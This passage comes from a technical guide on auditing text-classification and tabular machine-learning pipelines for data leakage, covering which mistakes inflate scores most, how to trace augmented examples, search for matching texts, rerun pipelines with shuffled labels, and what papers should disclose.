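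Oliver and colleagues found the same problem with methods that use unlabelled images. An earlier paper had reported that one such method reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 12.4%. When they tuned the method and its baseline with 1,000 trials each, the method reduced the error rate only from 20.3% to 16.4%. They also used a different network, so tuning may not fully explain the smaller improvement.

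Methods given the same computing time can still be tuned unequally. In one experiment in the medical-image comparison, the search tried 111 settings for a fast method and 59 for a slower one, and the study suggests that this explains the fast method's advantage. A fair test of augmentation tries as many settings without it as with it, and includes a run on unaugmented copies of the training data for the same number of training steps.

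## Auditing a pipeline for leakage

An auditor, such as a reviewer or a colleague from another team, usually starts with a finished score, some data files and perhaps the code. Checking every step can take days, so it makes sense to start with the mistakes that raise scores the most. Two 2026 studies, both on tabular data, compared several mistakes under the same conditions.

### What to check first

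Roth ran a correct and a leaky version of the same procedure on up to 2,047 two-class datasets. Sharma did the same on eight datasets with three types of model, for 600 paired comparisons. The table shows the average change in AUC. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a customer's name, with the average label of that category's examples.

| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaling features using all the data** | 0.000 | 0.000 |
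| **Filling in missing values using all the data** | – | −0.001 |
| **Stopping training by the test score** | +0.008 | – |
| **Copying test rows into training (10% in Roth, 20% in Sharma)** | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
| **Selecting features using all the labels** | +0.001 to +0.018 | +0.019 |
| **Target encoding using all the labels** | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| **Keeping the best of ten settings by test score** | +0.040 | – |
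| **Keeping the best of ten random seeds** | +0.045 | – |

The studies agree well where they overlap. Steps that ignore the labels had almost no effect, while copying test rows or using test labels usually added one to two and a half points. Only Roth measured the effect of selecting on test scores, which was the largest. An auditor should therefore first ask how many settings and seeds the team tried, and which data it used to compare them.

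Part of the 0.040 reflects real differences between settings, because Roth compared the best of ten settings with one picked at random. Roth estimates that luck accounts for 88% of the effect with 2,000 rows but 10% with 10,000. The figure for seeds is also uncertain. In a second experiment in the same paper, the gain from ten seeds was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed.

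Selection was much more harmful on small datasets. With 200 rows, keeping the best setting added 0.068 and keeping the best seed added 0.084, while scaling on all the data added 0.002. Most teams that augment their data have few labelled examples, so they are closer to this case than to the averages in the table.

Copied test rows inflated scores most when the model could memorise them. In Roth's experiments, naive Bayes gained least from copies, followed by logistic regression, and unrestricted decision trees gained most. Sharma measured gains of 0.7 points for logistic regression and 2.6 for random forests. Roth expects neural networks without regularisation to gain at least as much as random forests, but did not test any.

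Roth's oversampling figures include the largest effect in the paper, a gain of 0.247 with 50 rows, but they are harder to use because the paper describes the procedure inconsistently. The introduction describes copies that stay inside the training split, while the results section describes oversampling before the split, and only the latter would be leakage.

Roth calls it an open question whether any of these results carry over to text. One reason for doubt is that text data can have many more features per row. Selecting features with all the labels added only 0.001 on 72 typical datasets, but 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. A word-frequency classifier trained on 1,000 messages with 5,000 different words has fifty features for every ten rows.

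Steps that ignore the labels may also matter more for text. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that such steps can push a score in either direction, especially with few examples and many features. In one of their examples, each item belongs to one of C equally common categories, and a program predicts an item's value from its category's average. It treats any category that occurs only once in the whole dataset as rare and predicts zero for it. A held-out item counts towards its own category's total, so its category is less likely to look rare than a new item's. With n training items, one held-out item and no noise, the measured error is too low by:

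(n/C) × (1 − 1/C)^n

With 100 training items and 50 categories, the measured squared error is 0.13, while the error on new items is 0.40. With 500 training items, both are close to zero.

Many text programs have a similar rule that drops words occurring in only one message. If "locker" occurs in one training message and one validation message, the program keeps it when building the vocabulary from all the data but drops it when using only the training data. Roth tested a vocabulary built from all the data but grouped the result with the near-zero effects, without giving a separate figure.

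In another of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, the measured error was too high, which could have led a team to reject a useful model. They also found that seven of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation had first preprocessed the whole dataset. Fitting each preprocessing step on the training data and applying it unchanged to the rest avoids the problem with almost no extra work. An auditor can leave this check until after those for selection and copying, but should not skip it for a small text dataset.

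### Tracing where each training example came from

For each training row, the auditor uses the team's records to find which original it came from, which program or model produced it, and which labelled examples that model learned from. This is the only check that can reveal all three routes of leakage, because a teacher model trained on validation labels can leak them without any validation text appearing in the training data. It needs no threshold, since a single link to an evaluation item justifies investigating. It misses anything the records leave out, such as the training data of a downloaded model. If the team kept no records, the auditor can rerun its augmentation script on the training originals alone and compare the output with the file the team used.

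*OPTIMSYN* shows why this check should come before any search for matching texts. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write instructions for generating question-and-answer pairs, and rewarded it according to how much each pair was likely to help another model on a validation set. In their medical experiments, this validation set was the official test split of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They also ran a standard toolkit that searches training data for benchmark texts. Such a search can't reveal the test split's influence on the generated pairs, because a generated question can help with the test questions without resembling any of them.

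The model trained on the generated data scored 58.8% on MedQA, compared with 51.5% for the base model. If Fan and colleagues computed these scores on the same test split, some of the gain may come from leakage.

### Searching for matching texts

Text searches can find copies that are missing from the records, and texts that a generator memorised before the project began. The auditor should compare the evaluation texts with everything the model trained on, including generated and pseudo-labelled texts. It is best to start with the fastest search and use slower ones for whatever is left.

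An audit starts with exact matching, in which a script lowercases all texts, replaces punctuation with spaces, collapses repeated spaces and looks for identical texts. Gupta compared ten matching rules on the purchase descriptions, from identical characters to the same words in any order. The share of test descriptions that also occurred in training ranged from 54.7% to 61.9% in the California data and from 60.6% to 61.6% in the Washington data, so the choice of rule mattered little. Exact matching needs no threshold, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed. It also flags short messages that many customers really send, such as "Where is my order?".

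The next search is for shared n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. It finds lightly edited copies and texts quoted inside longer ones. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 counted 13 shared words as contamination, and those of GPT-4 counted 50 shared characters. Both limits are too long for many complaints. For short messages, it works better to measure the share of a validation message's three-word sequences that also occur in a training message.

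Shorter sequences produce more accidental matches. Elangovan and colleagues measured how similar each SST-2 test sentence was to its closest training sentence. The average similarity was 46% for single words, 17% for pairs and 1.4% for three-word sequences. Standard phrases also cause false alarms. Yang and colleagues cite two different algebra questions with the same four answer options. Greetings and signatures in customer messages have the same effect, so the auditor should remove them before comparing texts.

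An embedding search can find paraphrases that share few words. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a whole text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. For each validation message, the search returns the training texts with the most similar embeddings. Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. On the exam questions in MMLU, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. It is usually safer to sort the pairs by similarity and read down the list until the matches stop. Similarity is also a poor measure of how much a text helped the model. Fan and colleagues found that the embedding similarity between generated data and validation data often failed to predict how well a model trained on the generated data would do.

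Yang and colleagues' own method, the LLM decontaminator, uses an embedding search to find the few training texts closest to each test item, then uses a strong language model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a reworded version of it. With 200 validation messages and five candidates for each, this takes 1,000 requests, whereas checking every validation message against a pool of 50,000 training messages would take ten million. The method misses any paraphrase that the embedding search doesn't return.

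The judge has no numerical threshold, so the wording of the question it is given determines what counts as a match. Yang and colleagues describe pairs of maths problems that differ only in names and numbers, and leave open whether these are contamination. For complaints, a useful question is whether someone could have produced one message just by rewording the other, since being about the same topic is not enough.

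To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 MMLU question pairs, half matching and half random. The table shows each method's lowest and highest F1 across three subjects.

| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten-word sequences** | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **English embeddings** | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| **Multilingual embeddings** | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
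| **Language-model judge** | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The judge was the only method that worked well in every column, but the test favoured it in two ways. The reworded questions were made to escape string matching, so the zeros for ten-word sequences are partly a result of the test's design. Random pairs are also easy to reject. A real audit gives the judge the most similar pairs in the dataset, so false alarms will be more common than these scores suggest.

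### One complaint and four versions of it

Suppose the validation set contains "The delivery was late and the driver was rude." The table shows how each search would handle four versions of this message in the training set, along with a different customer's message that uses similar words. The first two result columns are exact. The last two show typical model results, which vary by model.

| Training text | Exact match | Shared three-word sequences | Embedding search | Language-model judge |
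|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy:** "the delivery was late and the driver was rude" | Yes | 7 of 7 | Closest match | Match |
| **Word swap:** "The delivery was delayed and the driver was impolite." | No | 3 of 7 | Very close | Match |
| **Back-translation:** "The delivery came late and the driver was unfriendly." | No | 3 of 7 | Very close | Match |
| **Free paraphrase:** "My parcel turned up hours behind schedule, and the man who brought it insulted me." | No | 0 of 7 | Close, but other complaints may be closer | Match, if the search returns it |
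| **Different message:** "The delivery was early and the driver was polite." | No | 3 of 7 | Very close | No match |

Any word-sequence threshold low enough to flag the word swap also flags the fifth text, a different message with the opposite meaning and probably a different label. If the team automatically deleted every flagged text, it would lose useful training examples. If the team kept origin records, it could use them to link all four versions to the validation message without flagging the fifth text.

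An auditor can set similarity thresholds using two groups of pairs whose relation is known. The first group matches each training original with its variants. The second matches each message with the most similar message from a different customer. A good threshold flags most pairs in the first group and few enough in the second for someone to read them all.

Even a confirmed match may be a coincidence, because two customers can make the same complaint in similar words. To estimate how often this happens, the auditor can run the same search on new messages that can't have leaked. If 3% of the new messages have a match in the training set but 15% of the validation messages do, most of the validation matches probably come from leakage.

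### Checks on the model's scores

After finding matches, the auditor still has to measure how much they raised the score. The simplest way is to compare accuracy on evaluation items with and without a match, but the difference also reflects how hard the items are. Suppose 40 of the 200 validation messages have a near copy in training. The model classifies 38 of these correctly (95%) and 128 of the other 160 (80%). The auditor then removes the matching training texts and retrains the model, which now gets 35 of the 40 right and still gets 128 of the 160. Half of the 15-point gap remains because the matched messages are easier. The leak added three correct answers, or 1.5 points of accuracy on the whole set.

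This check is still necessary with a stronger model. In Gupta's California data, the fine-tuned DistilBERT scored 54.0% on repeated descriptions and 29.6% on new ones. The gap was about as wide for naive Bayes, a much simpler model.

A second check is to compare the model with a nearest-neighbour lookup. If the lookup does almost as well as a large language model, the test set may contain many near copies of training examples, as it did in the Washington purchase data. The task may also be easy, so the auditor should run both again on a group split and see whether the lookup loses more. A baseline that always predicts the most common class is also useful, because it can't benefit from copies. In Gupta's comparison, this baseline's score still differed by up to 2.1 points between the random and group splits, because the mix of classes had changed. Differences of that size are therefore weak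 evidence of a leak.

A score higher than the data allows can be a sign of leakage. If 20 identical messages ask "Where is my order?" and people labelled 12 of them as complaints and 8 as other, no classifier that sees only the text can get more than 12 right. The highest accuracy such a classifier could reach on a dataset is the sum of the most common label's count for each distinct text, divided by the total number of texts, including duplicates. Gupta calculated this limit as 79.4% for the most detailed codes in the California data and 98.4% in the Washington data. A claimed accuracy of 85% on the California data would therefore point to a leak, a different selection of records, or a model that used more than the text. On a small test set, a score can exceed the full dataset's limit by chance, so the auditor should calculate the limit for the test set itself.

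### Rerunning the pipeline with shuffled labels

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives a short program that, like Dwork and colleagues' simulation, finds patterns in pure noise. The program selects 25 of 10,000 random features using all 200 rows before splitting the data, and its classifier then reaches 76% accuracy on random labels.

An auditor can test a pipeline for leakage by shuffling the labels of the original examples once, then rerunning everything, including the augmentation, the teacher and the selection of settings. If the test score is clearly better than chance, information about the test labels has reached the model. With two equally common classes and 200 test examples, a model that does no better than chance will score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs, so the auditor should repeat the test with several different shuffles.

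Rerunning the pipeline with randomly shuffled labels can reveal copied messages and preprocessing or teacher models that used test labels. It can also show how much a team gained by picking the best of many settings on its validation set, because with random labels the best setting beats chance only by luck. It can't detect that a language model memorised the benchmark's real labels, because the shuffled labels no longer match them. It also misses shortcuts such as recognising an author, because shuffling breaks the link between authors and labels. A simple model may not memorise random labels well enough to reveal a few copied messages.

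### Rerunning the pipeline in the right order

The most direct way to measure inflation is to correct the pipeline, run it again and report both scores. Arango and colleagues exposed the inflated hate-speech results this way. Everything else should stay the same, including the model settings, the number of training steps and, where possible, the test messages.

The auditor should correct all known leaks together before drawing conclusions. Roth combined four leaks in the same pipeline, and in 92% of datasets their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If a team fixes one leak while another remains, the score may hardly change, and the team could wrongly conclude that the leak it fixed was harmless.

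Repeating the comparison on several splits also helps, because the error margins in published results are often too narrow. The usual 95% interval from five-fold cross-validation divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of five. Roth found that this interval contained the score on a large held-out sample only 55% of the time, compared with about 87% without the division.

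### Testing on new data

If the auditor can't rerun the pipeline, or suspects that a language model memorised the benchmark, the best remaining check is to test the model on newly collected texts. The team freezes its model first, and people then label the texts without seeing the model's answers. Yang and colleagues recommend replacing fixed benchmarks for language models with regularly held tests that are each used only once, similar to programming contests.

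A lower score on new data doesn't prove a leak. Roth cites a new test set for ImageNet, built to match the original collection method, on which the accuracy of every model fell by 11 to 14 points. Roth attributes the drop to years of reusing the old test set, but slightly harder images would have had the same effect. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor can score the augmented model alongside a simple model that wasn't exposed to the suspected leak. If both lose five points, the new texts are probably harder, but if only the augmented model does, a leak is more likely.

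Small samples can only reveal large leaks. Suppose a model scores 84% on 200 old messages and 79% on 200 new ones. The 95% margin of error for this difference is about ±7.6 points, so the five-point drop could be chance. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 460 messages in each set.

### Tools that find leakage in code

Some programs look for leakage by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. The tool that Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues built follows each dataset through a notebook, a file that combines code with its results, and works out which data the program uses for training and which for evaluation. It also classifies common library functions by what they do to rows:

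- Functions that treat each row separately, such as replacing missing values with a fixed number, are safe before the split.
- Functions that combine information from several rows, such as calculating an average, can leak if they run on all the data.
- Functions that create new rows from old ones, such as SMOTE, make any later random split suspect.

The tool reports three problems: evaluation data that overlap with the training data, preprocessing that uses both, and the lack of a test set that the program uses only once.

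To measure the tool's accuracy, the researchers checked 100 public notebooks by hand. The tool could analyse 94 of them and reported 41 problems, of which 40 were real, a precision of 97.6%. It missed 19 others, a recall of 67.8%. A warning from the tool is therefore much stronger evidence of leakage than a clean report is of its absence. Checking by hand isn't fully reliable either, since the first reviewer mislabelled seven of the 100 notebooks.

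The researchers then ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, and it flagged at least one problem in 29.6% of them. The share was 33.0% for course assignments and 16.2% for tutorials. In 6.5% of all notebooks, the tool flagged overlap between evaluation and training data, the category that includes augmentation and oversampling before the split. These are unchecked warnings, and they don't show how much any score changed. Some notebooks flagged for lacking a test set may have had one stored elsewhere.

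Recall is probably lower for pipelines that augment or pseudo-label text. The tool recognises functions in five common libraries, so it may not recognise that a team's own back-translation script creates new rows. Several of the 19 missed problems involved models that were saved to a file and loaded again. Text pipelines often do the same with data, writing the augmented messages in one script and training on them in another. The tool also does not check for splits that ignore authors or dates, or for language models that were already trained on the test data.

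Later tools are similar. Roth cites a 2025 program that tracks which part of the data each step has used, with 93% precision. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) builds the analysis from *Data Leakage in Notebooks* into a code editor, where it lists the line of each suspected leak and suggests a correction. Its developers did not measure its detection accuracy separately. The original analysis takes about three seconds per notebook, so running one of these tools is a quick first step, but the auditor still has to trace the data between scripts.

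### What a paper should disclose

Many of these checks are impossible if a paper says only that it used "an 80/20 split with data augmentation". Kapoor and Narayanan have published a general reporting checklist for leakage. For a paper that augments or pseudo-labels text, the following details matter most:

- how the team split the data, which related texts it kept together, and whether it did this before augmenting
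- the number of texts in each set, the share of each class, and who labelled the evaluation texts
- the source of every added text, including the generator's name and version, the prompts and the origin of any examples in them
- which labelled texts each teacher or fine-tuned generator trained on
- how many settings, seeds and metrics the team tried, and which data it used to choose between them
- which searches for matching texts it ran, with their thresholds, the number of matches and what it did about them
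- the scores of a nearest-neighbour lookup and of a model without augmentation that received the same amount of tuning
- the code, the identifiers of the texts in each set, and the predictions for each test text
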